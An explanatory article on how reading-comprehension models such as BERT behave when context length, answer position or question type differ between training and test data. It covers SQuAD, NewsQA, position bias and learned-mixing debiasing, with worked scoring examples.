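# Do reading-comprehension models stay reliable when context length, answer position or question type changes?

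## What does a reading-comprehension score measure?

In computer science, reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from an accompanying text. This text is called the *context*, and it may be one paragraph or a whole book. A reading-comprehension model is a program that does this task. Around 2020, the usual model was a neural network trained on thousands of example questions to pick the answer out of the context. By 2025 and 2026, general-purpose language models, the kind behind chat assistants, also did this task.

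Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers, and usually report the average score. That average depends on the benchmark's mix of text lengths, answer positions and question types. A model can have a good average and still do badly on long texts or certain types of question if the benchmark contains few of them.

### From one question to a score

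SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is one of the best-known benchmarks. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) illustrate it with a passage about the weather that mentions "atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the reference answer is "gravity".

SQuAD is a test of *extractive question answering*: the model has to mark the start and end of the answer inside the context. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe what became a standard way to do this. BERT is a neural network that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides. Call the vector for token $i$ $T_i$. For question answering, Devlin and colleagues add just two further vectors, $S$ for starts and $E$ for ends. The product $S \cdot T_i$ is the token's score as a possible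 start, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

The formula for ends is the same, with $E$ in place of $S$. Training raises the probabilities of the correct start and end. To answer a new question, the program adds the start score of token $i$ to the end score of token $j$ for every pair where $j$ does not come before $i$, then outputs the span with the highest sum.

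Suppose the last three words of the weather phrase get these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | falls | under | gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start score | 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| End score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

The span "gravity" scores 2.9 + 5.0 = 7.9, and "under gravity" scores 3.1 + 5.0 = 8.1. So the model outputs "under gravity", which is one word too long.

SQuAD has two measures for such an answer. *Exact match* (EM) is 1 if the output is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. One of the two output words is in the reference, so precision is 1/2; the output contains the whole reference, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

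$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Each question in SQuAD's development and test sets has at least three reference answers from different people, and the output gets its highest score against any of them. If one of those people had highlighted "under gravity", the same output would have earned full marks on both measures. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, normally given as a percentage.

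Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) describe the same problem in *NewsQA*, where "1996" and "in 1996" are equally correct but the F1 between them is given as 0.5, although SQuAD's formula gives 0.67 here too. The problem also lowers human scores. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on the SQuAD test set at 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1, and most of the mismatches came from a non-essential phrase that one person included and another left out. Human scores also depend on how they are measured. On the development set, human performance was 90.5 F1 by the original method, but only 80.7 when Trischler and colleagues had four people answer 1,000 of the questions and compared their answers with the crowdworkers'. The smaller version of BERT reached 80.8 EM and 88.5 F1 on that set, which puts its F1 between the two human scores.

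A general language model takes the context and question as input and writes an answer one token at a time, without start and end scores or any requirement to copy from the text. EM and F1 still apply if the scorer compares only the words, not their position in the context. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) scored a competition for extractive models this way. But if the expected answer is "gravity" and a model writes "Precipitation falls because of gravity", the four extra words reduce EM to 0 and F1 to 0.33, even though the answer is correct. A language model's low F1 can therefore result from how it words its answers, and checking for this requires reading the outputs. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a test on long texts, uses multiple-choice questions partly because freely written answers are hard to grade fairly.

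### Five datasets and their contexts

Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's 107,785 questions while reading Wikipedia paragraphs. For NewsQA, one group of workers wrote questions after seeing only the headline and summary points of a CNN article, and a second group looked for the answers in the full article. Natural Questions pairs real Google queries with whole Wikipedia pages. Annotators marked a passage that answers the query and, where they could, a short answer within it.

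For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took questions from trivia websites, then gathered documents for them from web searches and Wikipedia. They kept documents that contain the answer string, but by their own check, only a little over three quarters of these support the answer. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked workers to write questions that take two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer, such as which of two people is older. In one version of the test, they shuffle the two needed paragraphs with eight distractor paragraphs. HotpotQA is still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses 500 of its questions to evaluate systems built on language models.

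Context lengths depend heavily on the version of the dataset. When Fisch and colleagues converted all five datasets to one format for their competition, they cut every context at 800 tokens, dropped HotpotQA's distractor paragraphs, and used only the marked passage from each Natural Questions page.

| Dataset | Original context | Average tokens in the competition version |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | One Wikipedia paragraph | 137 |
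| NewsQA | One CNN article | 599 |
| Natural Questions | A Wikipedia page, roughly 4,000 tokens | 153 |
| TriviaQA | Web or Wikipedia documents, 2,895 words on average | 784 |
| HotpotQA | Ten paragraphs with distractors, 41 sentences on average | 232 |

The HotpotQA sentence count comes from *QAScore* (2022), and the Natural Questions estimate is based on the number of windows given two paragraphs below. TriviaQA's 784 is so close to the 800-token limit that most of its contexts must have been cut off at the end. Readers can't tell from the name alone whether a result "on Natural Questions" involves 150 tokens of text or 4,000.

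### Texts longer than the model's input

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at once, including the question. In 2021, Pang and colleagues wrote that most of the best models still handled only a few hundred words at a time. A SQuAD paragraph usually fits within that limit, but a Wikipedia page does not, so developers split longer texts into overlapping windows.

Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019), in *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, take windows of text from each page, starting a new one every 128 tokens from the beginning of the page to the end, and put the question at the front of each. An average page gives 30 windows. The model processes each window separately, and the program then picks the best span from all of them.

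Most windows do not contain the answer, so the model must be able to reject them. BERT's input always begins with a special marker token. In training, Alberti and colleagues used this marker as the "correct" start and end for any window without an answer. At test time, they subtract the marker's start and end scores from a span's, so a window where the marker scores highly is unlikely to supply the final answer. About 98% of their training windows had no answer, partly because half the pages had none, and they kept only one in fifty of these windows to balance the training set. They also put numbered tags in front of paragraphs, tables and lists, because answers were much more common in the first few.

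When a page is split into windows, an answer's position in the page differs from its position in the model's input. With these settings, a word in the middle of a page appears in three or four windows, at a different distance from the start of each. If a question needs two sentences that are more than about 500 tokens apart, no window contains both. Current language models can take hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single input, so they mostly avoid the splitting.

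### The average and its parts

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly split SQuAD's articles into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for the final test. This is *in-distribution* testing because, apart from chance differences, the test questions have the same mix of subjects, lengths and answer types as the training questions. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of examples a model was trained or tested on and the mix it is given later. Examples from a different source or mix are *out-of-distribution*. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, point out that the standard SQuAD test covers a single distribution, paragraphs from Wikipedia. They define the *distribution gap* as the difference between a model's expected errors on two distributions.

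An official test set can differ systematically from its training set. HotpotQA's development and test sets exclude the questions that Yang and colleagues' baseline model answered correctly with high confidence, but its training set includes them. Questions whose answer must satisfy several properties make up 32% of the largest part of the training data and 15% of the development set.

To find out where a model is weak, researchers divide a benchmark into *subsets*, each defined by some property of its examples, such as context length, answer position or question type. If every question falls into exactly one subset, the overall score is

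$$\text{overall score} = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $w_k$ is subset $k$'s share of the questions and $s_k$ is the model's score on it. The overall score can therefore change because the shares change, while the model and all its subset scores stay exactly as they were.

The following example uses published figures. Rajpurkar and colleagues report the F1 scores of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, for ten types of answer in SQuAD. Trischler and colleagues sorted the answers in NewsQA into nearly the same types. The table counts NewsQA's separate class of prepositional phrases under "other".

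| Answer type | Model's F1 on SQuAD | Share of SQuAD (%) | Share of NewsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 72.1 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Other number | 62.5 | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| Person | 56.2 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| Location | 55.4 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Other entity | 52.2 | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| Common noun phrase | 46.5 | 31.8 | 22.2 |
| Adjective phrase | 37.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Verb phrase | 31.2 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Clause | 34.3 | 3.7 | 18.3 |
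| Other | 34.8 | 2.7 | 15.0 |

Weighting the ten scores by SQuAD's shares gives 51.1, which matches the reported 51.0 up to rounding. Weighting the same ten scores by NewsQA's shares gives 46.9, about four points lower, even though none of the individual scores changed.

Its real score on NewsQA would differ from 46.9, since news articles would change the ten scores as well. Write $w'_k$ and $s'_k$ for the new shares and scores. The whole change is then

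$$\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,s_k + \sum_k w'_k\,(s'_k - s_k)$$

The first sum is the effect of the new mix of answer types. The second, which is the part relevant to reliability, is the effect of the model doing better or worse on the same type of answer.

An average score can hide a failure on a rare answer type. If the logistic regression got every clause answer in SQuAD wrong, its overall score would fall by only 1.3 points, because clauses are 3.7% of the answers. With NewsQA's mix of answer types, the same failure would lower the score by 6.3 points.

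The identity holds only if the subsets don't overlap and the score is an average over questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues sort questions by the reasoning involved, but a question can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to 126%. SQuAD's EM and F1 are averages over questions, but the F1 that Alberti and colleagues report for Natural Questions is calculated from precision and recall over the whole dataset, and no weighted sum of subset F1s will reproduce it exactly.

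Researchers use subsets and altered contexts in three experimental designs to answer different questions. In *cross-subset training*, they train a model on one subset and test it on another, as Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022) did in *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*. In *subset scoring*, they score one trained model on several subsets separately, as Rajpurkar and colleagues did with answer types. In a *controlled test*, they keep the question and its evidence and change the rest of the context, as Trischler and colleagues did when they lengthened SQuAD passages with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia article.

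## What happens when training and test examples come from different parts of the same dataset?

Researchers usually use *domain* to mean the source or subject of a text, such as news, Wikipedia or medicine. Fisch and colleagues, for instance, treated each of the 18 datasets in their competition as one "sub-domain". Lyu and colleagues apply the idea within a single dataset. In SQuAD, questions about people could be one domain and questions about numbers another. A model trained only on questions about people might do badly on questions about numbers, even though all the text comes from Wikipedia.

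According to Lyu and colleagues' talk slides, if a property such as question type is not a source of bias, models trained on different subsets should get the same or nearly the same scores.

### Training on one subset at a time

The researchers used BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, with SQuAD 1.1 (the original SQuAD) and the competition version of NewsQA. For each property, they divided the training questions into subsets and drew samples from each subset, starting at 500 questions and increasing by 500. They trained a separate model on each sample for two passes. Then they divided the development questions by the same property and scored every model on every subset.

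Equal sample sizes matter here because a model trained on a common question type would otherwise benefit from more data. The rarest question type makes up 11.4% of NewsQA's 74,160 training questions, or about 8,450. This is probably why the samples for question type stop at 8,000, while those for the other properties go up to 25,000.

### Question type

Lyu and colleagues sorted the questions into five classes using a second BERT model, which they trained on an older collection of labelled questions.

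| Question type | Example | Share of SQuAD training set (%) | Share of NewsQA training set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or group | "Who was sentenced to death in February?" | 20.7 | 30.0 |
| Location | "Where is the theology library at Notre Dame?" | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Other entity | "What was the name of the film about Jack Kevorkian?" | 27.6 | 16.9 |
| Number or date | "How many tons of cereal did Kelloggs donate?" | 24.5 | 18.8 |
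| Description or reason | "What are suspects blamed for?" | 15.5 | 22.6 |

The models learned to answer each type of question mainly from examples of that type. Adding more number questions to the training set kept raising F1 on number questions, but raised F1 on the other four types only a little. The pattern was clearest for people and numbers in SQuAD, and for people, locations and numbers in NewsQA.

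Lyu and colleagues suspect that wording and narrative style differ between question types. A simpler possibility, which they did not test, is that a model learns to look for one kind of answer and mostly ignore the question. This can work well if every correct answer in training is a number or a date, but looking for numbers is useless for a question about a person.

The paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on SQuAD or NewsQA, and some questions are probably in the wrong class. Random mistakes would put number questions into the other training sets and make the types look more alike, so the real difference between types may be somewhat larger than the curves show.

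### Length and position

For the other properties, Lyu and colleagues split each dataset at the median. The table shows the medians and the average value in the lower and upper group. (In the paper, the "long" and "short" labels on the average lengths are evidently the wrong way round, since the "long" contexts average 85 words and the "short" ones 156. They are corrected here.)

| Property | SQuAD median | SQuAD group averages | NewsQA median | NewsQA group averages |
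|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context length, words | 110 | 85 and 156 | 534 | 350 and 641 |
| Question length, words | 10 | 7.8 and 13.6 | 6 | 5.0 and 8.7 |
| Answer length, words | 2 | 1.4 and 5.8 | 2 | 1.5 and 7.0 |
| Answer start, characters | 262 | 116 and 524 | 358 | 145 and 1,230 |
| Answer start, words | 46 | 19 and 93 | 67 | 28 and 235 |
| Answer start, sentences (first = 0) | 1 | 0.4 and 3.3 | 2 | 0.6 and 9.9 |

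The results are curves showing the ratio between two models' scores. For context length, one model trains on 5,000 questions with long contexts and another on 5,000 with short contexts. Both then answer the test questions with long contexts, and dividing the first model's score by the second's gives one point. The test questions with short contexts give another point. Repeating this for every sample size produces two curves.

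If it helps to train on contexts of the same length as the test contexts, the curve for long test contexts lies above 1 and the curve for short ones lies below 1. If it makes no difference, both curves are at 1.

Ratios exaggerate differences between low scores. A six-point gap gives a ratio of 4 when the scores are 8 and 2, but only 1.08 when they are 86 and 80. The left end of each curve, where the models have trained on only a few hundred questions, therefore needs caution. The paper's appendix also plots plain differences. It has no table of the scores behind the curves. It also reports no repeated training runs, so small gaps could be due to chance.

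For context length and question length, the curves fluctuate at small sample sizes and then converge to 1. For answer length, they stay apart. Compared with the model trained on short answers, the model trained on long answers does much better on long answers and much worse on short ones.

The lengths of the models' answers help explain this. On SQuAD, models trained on long answers gave answers averaging 6.41 words, against 2.78 for those trained on short answers. On NewsQA, the averages were 9.57 and 3.51. Answer length hardly differed between models trained on long contexts and those trained on short ones (4.03 and 4.13 words on SQuAD).

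A model that finds the right part of the passage still loses points if its answer is too long, like "under gravity" in the earlier example, or too short. For example, the answer to one SQuAD question is "gene duplication within an organism's genome", and a model that outputs only "gene duplication" gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.57. Part of the answer-length gap may therefore come from models that look in the right place but select too much or too little text.

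Differences in answer position between training and test examples also cause a lasting gap in performance. Models do much better on answers near the front of the passage if they were trained on front answers rather than back answers, and the reverse is true for answers near the back. The gap appears whether position is measured in characters, words or sentences, though it is smaller for sentences. Ko and colleagues had already reported a bias from sentence position in 2020.

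Lyu and colleagues think the cause is BERT's position embeddings, which are vectors that BERT adds to each token according to its place in the input. In the front half of SQuAD, almost every training answer starts within the first 46 words of the context, so training could tie high start scores to those positions. This is plausible, but none of their experiments tests it by changing the embeddings.

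### What the context-length result covers

Lyu and colleagues conclude in their slides that context length has only minor effects on how well models generalise, and that developers could therefore shorten contexts to make training cheaper. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion suggests.

Each ratio compares two models on the same test questions, so it would still be 1 if both models did equally badly on long contexts. The curves therefore indicate that the length of the *training* contexts matters little, but they don't measure whether questions about long contexts are harder to answer.

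Another experiment suggests that they can be. Lyu, in *Chenyang's Transfer Report*, a progress report on the same PhD research, trained BERT-base on full contexts and tested it on the development questions twice, once with the full context and once with only the sentence containing the answer. On NewsQA, F1 rose from 64.53 with the full article to 79.18 with the single sentence. On SQuAD, where the contexts are much shorter, it rose from 88.25 to 89.50.

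The two context groups are also fairly similar in length. In both datasets, long contexts are on average only about 1.8 times as long as short ones, and long questions are about 1.7 times as long as short ones. Long answers are more than four times as long as short ones. Back answers start about five times as far into the text as front answers in SQuAD, and about eight times as far in NewsQA. Context length and question length, the two properties with no lasting gap, are thus also the two with the smallest contrast after a median split. This makes it hard to conclude that context length matters less than answer position, because the experiment varied context length much less.

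The result is also limited to short inputs, because Lyu and colleagues split them into windows of at most 384 tokens, including the question. Most SQuAD paragraphs fit into one window, whether they count as long or short. Longer NewsQA articles are split into more windows, but no article is longer than 800 tokens. The result is therefore not evidence about contexts of thousands of tokens, or about models that take such a context as a single input.

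Lyu's progress report also tests a much larger contrast, between training on full contexts and training on single sentences. The table gives F1.

| Dataset | Training contexts | Tested on full contexts | Tested on single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Full | 88.25 | 89.50 |
| SQuAD | Single sentence | 83.64 | 89.34 |
| NewsQA | Full | 64.53 | 79.18 |
| NewsQA | Single sentence | 50.00 | 80.85 |

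Training on single sentences lowers scores by 4.6 points on full SQuAD paragraphs and by 14.5 points on full NewsQA articles. So developers can't shorten training contexts indefinitely if the model will later have to handle long ones.

Length may not be the only cause of this loss. A single-sentence context has no other sentences for the model to learn to reject. It also puts every answer near its start, whereas answers in the original NewsQA articles start more than 100 words in on average. Some of the 14.5 points could therefore be another effect of answer position.

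The loss is much smaller when models are trained on full contexts and tested on single sentences than the other way around. On single sentences, models trained on full contexts score 0.2 points higher on SQuAD and 1.7 points lower on NewsQA than models trained on single sentences. Lyu found a similar asymmetry after splitting questions by how many words they share with the context. Models trained on low-overlap questions also did well on high-overlap ones, but models trained on high-overlap questions did not do comparably well on low-overlap ones. A mismatch between training and test examples seems to do less harm when the training examples are harder.

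### Subsets that differ in several ways

A split by one property usually changes others as well. Lyu and colleagues give the averages for each question type in the training data:

| Question type | SQuAD answer length (words) | SQuAD answer start (word) | NewsQA answer length (words) | NewsQA answer start (word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person or group | 2.82 | 55 | 2.82 | 101 |
| Location | 2.78 | 54 | 2.87 | 108 |
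| Other entity | 3.04 | 55 | 4.27 | 144 |
| Number or date | 2.08 | 56 | 2.07 | 145 |
| Description or reason | 5.82 | 60 | 7.62 | 160 |

In SQuAD, answers to description questions are almost three times as long as answers to number questions. If a model trained on number questions fails on description questions, the cause could be the question type, the answer length, or both. Splitting by answer length creates the same problem. Description questions make up 38% of NewsQA's long-answer group but only 9% of its short-answer group, so a difference in performance between the groups could be partly due to question type.

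Splitting NewsQA by answer position has the same problem, because it changes the mix of question types. Answers about people start about 60 words earlier than answers to description questions, perhaps because news articles tend to name the main people near the top. When the split is by character position, 37% of questions in the front group are about people, compared with 23% in the back group.

In SQuAD, questions about people, locations and other entities have almost the same average answer length and position, but the models learned to answer questions about people mainly from other questions about people. Neither length nor position is likely to explain this, so question type seems to matter independently of them.

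Answer position is the most likely cause of the gap in SQuAD when the data are split by character position. Each question type's share differs by at most 1.4 percentage points between the front and back groups, and answers average 3.06 words in the front group and 3.26 in the back. The back group has longer contexts (131 words against 109), but splitting by context length produced no lasting gap. In NewsQA, the front and back groups also differ in question type and answer length (3.28 and 4.75 words), so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to position.

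### Length as a domain in machine translation

Lyu and colleagues built partly on translation research by Variš and Bojar (2021), who argue in *Sequence Length is a Domain* that a neural network can become so specialised in the lengths of its training examples that examples of other lengths are like data from a different domain.

In a deliberately simple first test, they trained small transformers (BERT is also a transformer) to edit strings made up of two characters, such as 0 and 1. The six tasks were copying a string, reversing it, and adding or removing a character at either end. Each network trained on 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 characters and was tested on strings that were not in its training set.

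On test strings of 11 to 15 characters, accuracy was 100% for every task except reversing, where it was 84.4%. On strings of 16 to 20 characters, it was 0% for all six tasks. On strings of up to 10 characters, it was 62.6% for copying, 0.1% for removing the last character and 0% for reversing. Copying 16 characters requires the same skills as copying 15, so the networks had evidently not learned a general rule for copying.

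Variš and Bojar then did the same with translation from English to Czech. They sorted sentence pairs by the number of tokens in the Czech sentence (1 to 10, 11 to 20 and so on up to 80) and trained one model for each range. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. For every range of test lengths, the two best models were the one trained on that range and one trained on the full corpus.

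The models' outputs were roughly as long as their training sentences, regardless of input length. In one example, the English sentence says that a company does not collect its mail and closed its headquarters in Žižkov, a district of Prague, more than six years ago. The model trained on the shortest sentences left out the place and the date. The model trained on sentences of 51 to 60 tokens translated the whole sentence and then translated most of it again. At the extreme, the model trained on the longest sentences produced outputs about ten times as long as the shortest references.

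The amount of training data also differed, from 30.9 million sentence pairs for the shortest range to 0.4 million for the longest. Variš and Bojar therefore caution that the models for the two longest ranges may be weaker simply because they had less data. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by using samples of equal size.

To separate the effect of length from that of content, Variš and Bojar also trained new models on artificial examples, made by joining short sentences until the Czech side had 51 to 60 tokens. With two or three sentences per example, the models did about as well as one trained on real sentences of that length. With six very short sentences per example, performance dropped for test sentences of more than 40 tokens, possibly because the training examples never required connecting words more than ten tokens apart. For the most part, then, the length of the training examples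 mattered more than whether they were genuinely long sentences.

When Variš and Bojar sorted the pairs by the length of the English input instead, the pattern was less clear. They conclude that the length of the output is what matters. This fits the question-answering results, where the context and question are the input and the answer is the output, because only answer length left a lasting gap. But the comparison is only approximate, because BERT marks where the answer starts and ends in the context instead of writing it token by token.

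In their translation experiments, Variš and Bojar also compared specialised models with a single model trained on the full corpus, which Lyu and colleagues did not do. They gave each test sentence to the model trained on its range of input lengths. Together, the specialised models reached a BLEU score of 18.9, against 19.1 for the single model, a difference within the margin of error. Continuing to train the full-corpus model on one length range made it worse at other lengths, especially longer ones, and the specialised models produced this way reached only 17.1 together.

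In the PhD thesis *Knowledge and pre-trained language models inside and out*, Lyu (2023) concludes that the internal characteristics of question-answering datasets can strongly bias a model. The splits by question type, answer length and answer position support this for models trained on a single subset. A model trained on all of SQuAD has examples of all five question types, short and long answers, and answers near the front and the back. It may still be weaker on some of them, but finding out would require scoring it on each subset separately.

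## Can a model trained on answers in one place find them elsewhere?

Lyu and colleagues' median split still leaves the training answers spread over half the context. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) used a much stronger skew in *Look at the First Sentence*. They trained models only on SQuAD questions whose answer is in the paragraph's first sentence, then tested them on the whole development set, where most answers come later.

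### Training on first-sentence answers

SQuAD has 87,599 training questions, and 28,263 of them have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. Ko and colleagues trained three extractive models on these 28,263 questions: BERT-base, BiDAF (an older network with recurrent layers) and XLNet (a transformer that encodes the distance between words instead of each word's place in the input). For comparison, they trained each model on a random sample of the same size. The table gives F1 on the full development set.

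| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| 28,263 with first-sentence answers | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same, contexts cut after the first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| The same, sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

BERT scored 47.6 points lower when trained only on examples with answers in the first sentence than when trained on the random sample. The two training sets are the same size, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference.

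The development set has 10,570 questions, and 3,637 of them have first-sentence answers. BERT's F1 was 85.81 on these and 12.12 on the other 6,933. The weighted average is

$$\frac{3637}{10570} \times 85.81 + \frac{6933}{10570} \times 12.12 \approx 29.53 + 7.95 = 37.48$$

(For XLNet, the published subset scores of 87.24 and 16.77 give about 41.0 instead of 45.27, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. The drop is large either way.)

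Suppose 95% of the test answers were in the first sentence. The same model would score 0.95 × 85.81 + 0.05 × 12.12, or about 82.1. It would still miss almost every answer outside the first sentence, but a test set with the same skew as the training set would almost completely hide this failure, because 82.1 looks like an ordinary score.

A test set skewed toward first-sentence answers could even put the worse model ahead. In *Single-Sentence Reader*, Tran and Kretchmar (2023) repeated the experiment with the base and large versions of BERT and two later models based on it, RoBERTa and SpanBERT. The models with skewed training averaged 91.1 F1 on first-sentence answers and 22.9 on the rest. Those trained on a random sample of the same size averaged 90.3 and 89.8. If 95% of test answers were in the first sentence, the skewed models would score 87.7 overall and the others 90.3. The skewed models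 would score higher if that share rose above about 99%.

Larger models did no better on later answers. BERT scored 17.5 in both sizes, while the larger versions of RoBERTa and SpanBERT scored lower than the smaller ones (22.2 versus 34.3 for RoBERTa, and 20.2 versus 26.0 for SpanBERT).

Ko and colleagues accept that using answer position can help on a test set with the same skew as the training data, but they object that nobody can guarantee the same skew in the texts the model is used on in practice.

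BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.68 on questions answered in the first sentence and 88.61 on those answered later. The two groups of questions are therefore about equally hard for it, and the gap of more than 70 points comes from the mix of answer positions in the training data.

### Why the later sentences matter

The last two rows of the table are controls. In one, Ko and colleagues cut every training context after its first sentence. In the other, they shuffled the sentences instead. BERT recovered most of its score on the normal development set in both cases.

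Cutting the contexts still leaves the answers at the start of the input, so early answers alone are not enough to cause the failure. For the model to fail, the training contexts must also contain later sentences in which the answer never appears.

The way these models learn suggests why. For the start of an answer, the gradient of the training loss with respect to token $i$'s score is

$$P_{\text{start}}(i) - y_i$$

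where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Each training step pushes the score in the opposite direction, so a wrong token's score goes down in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives it. In the skewed training set, tokens in later sentences are wrong every time. The model can reduce its loss by giving them all low scores, whatever they mean. If the contexts end after one sentence, there are no later tokens to push down.

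Lyu and colleagues suspected that BERT's position embeddings caused its position bias. The embeddings may contribute, but the bias can occur without them, because BiDAF has none and still scored only 4.34 F1 on answers in later sentences. XLNet's relative position encoding helped a little.

Ko and colleagues also measured how similar each token's final vector in BERT was to its input vector. After skewed training, the similarity was high for the first few tokens of the passage and then dropped, and the model's output scores followed this similarity more closely than after normal training. But adding a penalty that pushed the model towards equal similarity at all positions only raised F1 from 37.48 to 39.96, so the uneven similarity may be more a symptom of the problem than its cause.

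Another simple remedy, randomizing the position numbers, worked better. BERT has 512 numbered input positions, and the researchers gave each training passage 384 of them, chosen at random but kept in order. This weakened the link between a word's number and its actual place, and raised F1 to 50.49.

Shuffling sentences produced much higher scores than either remedy, but Ko and colleagues don't recommend it as a general solution. A model can't learn to connect sentences properly if they are in the wrong order, and a bias towards certain word positions could remain.

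### Other sentences and other datasets

The first sentence isn't a special case. Ko and colleagues built similar training sets for later sentences and again tested on the whole development set:

| Sentence with the answer in training | Training questions | BiDAF F1 | BERT F1 | XLNet F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,593 | 25.74 | 43.14 | 55.01 |
| 3 | 15,567 | 19.04 | 52.89 | 54.56 |
| 4 | 10,379 | 16.50 | 58.01 | 58.74 |
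| 5 or later | 12,610 | 19.65 | 66.69 | 66.67 |

BERT's score rises down the table, even though the training sets mostly get smaller. Ko and colleagues explain that the first sentence always begins at the first word, while the start of the fourth varies a lot from passage to passage. Training on fourth-sentence answers therefore covers a wider range of word positions. The last row also combines answers from several sentences.

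The NewsQA and Natural Questions experiments used the competition versions of the datasets, with NewsQA articles shortened to 300 words. BERT trained on 17,000 NewsQA questions with first-sentence answers scored 27.99 on the development set, compared with 56.15 after training on 17,000 with later answers. On Natural Questions, with 40,000 training questions each, BERT scored higher after training on first-sentence answers (56.79) than on later ones (49.59). Training on the full datasets gave 69.94 on NewsQA and 78.79 on Natural Questions. Neither experiment included a random sample of equal size, so part of the gap from the full-data scores may come from having fewer training examples.

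### A repair that uses the bias during training

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) describes a way to train a model on biased data without it learning the bias. A second, deliberately crude model predicts the answer from the suspect feature alone. The method combines both models' predictions during training, then discards the crude model.

The simplest combination is a *product of experts*, which multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result so that it sums to 1. If $p$ is the main model's probability distribution and $b$ the bias model's, the combined distribution is

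$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Training adjusts only the main model, to make $\hat{p}$ as accurate as possible. If $b$ already favours the first sentence, making the main model favour it too improves $\hat{p}$ less. At test time, predictions use only $p$.

Clark and colleagues justify this with Bayes' rule. Call the bias feature $x^b$ and everything else in the example $x^{-b}$. If the two are independent once the correct answer $c$ is known, then

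$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b}) \, \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

The bias model estimates $p(c \mid x^b)$, which leaves the main model to estimate $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the prediction without the bias. In practice, Clark and colleagues leave out $p(c)$.

The independence assumption often fails, for example if other parts of the input reveal when the bias is unreliable. The main model may then learn to cancel out the bias model. Clark and colleagues showed this on a three-class classification task. They added a token that usually matched the correct class, and a second that marked the cases where the first was random. In those cases, the first token's class should get a probability of about 33%, but the main model gave it only 22.5%.

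Their solution, *learned mixing*, adds a weight $g$ that the program calculates for each example and learns along with the main model:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + g(X) \log b)$$

Here $X$ stands for the main model's internal vectors for the example, and $g(X)$ can't be negative. In the test with the extra tokens, $g$ fell to almost 0 whenever the bias was random, and the probability rose to 34.5%.

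Ko and colleagues' bias model is just an *answer prior*, not a neural network. The prior is how often the training answers fall in each sentence. For the skewed SQuAD set, it is 1 for every word in the first sentence and 0 for all others. The table shows F1 after training on first-sentence answers.

| Model | Repair | First-sentence answers | Later answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
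| BERT | Plain product | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| BERT | Learned mixing | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |
| BiDAF | None | 72.91 | 4.34 | 27.92 |
| BiDAF | Plain product | 73.87 | 4.48 | 28.36 |
| BiDAF | Learned mixing | 66.79 | 60.77 | 62.84 |
| XLNet | None | 87.24 | 16.77 | 45.27 |
| XLNet | Plain product | 87.88 | 39.93 | 56.43 |
| XLNet | Learned mixing | 82.05 | 77.65 | 79.16 |

Learned mixing brings BERT to within 3.4 points of the 85.06 reached with the random sample, and lowers its score on first-sentence answers by less than one point. BiDAF and XLNet lose five to six points on those answers.

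The plain product does so little partly because the equations in the paper use the frequencies themselves in place of $\log b$. That value is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for all others, so the plain product multiplies the weight of first-sentence words by only $e^1$, or about 2.7. A true log-probability would be 0 for the first sentence and minus infinity for all others, which would rule the others out. With learned mixing, $g(X)$ averaged 7.42 during BERT's training, and $e^{7.42}$ is about 1,670.

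Consider an invented passage of 120 words, with 24 in the first sentence, and a main model that gives every word the same score. Without a prior, the later sentences have 80% of the probability. With the plain product they still have 60%, so training continues to lower their scores. With a factor of 1,670 in favor of first-sentence words, they have about 0.2%, so training barely lowers their scores. Training can then focus on teaching the main model to distinguish between the words of the first sentence, a skill that also works in other sentences.

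This calculation assumes that the program follows the printed equations, and it uses the average of $g$ for every example. It also suggests why $g$ became so large. In this training set the prior is never wrong about the sentence, so a larger weight always reduces the loss.

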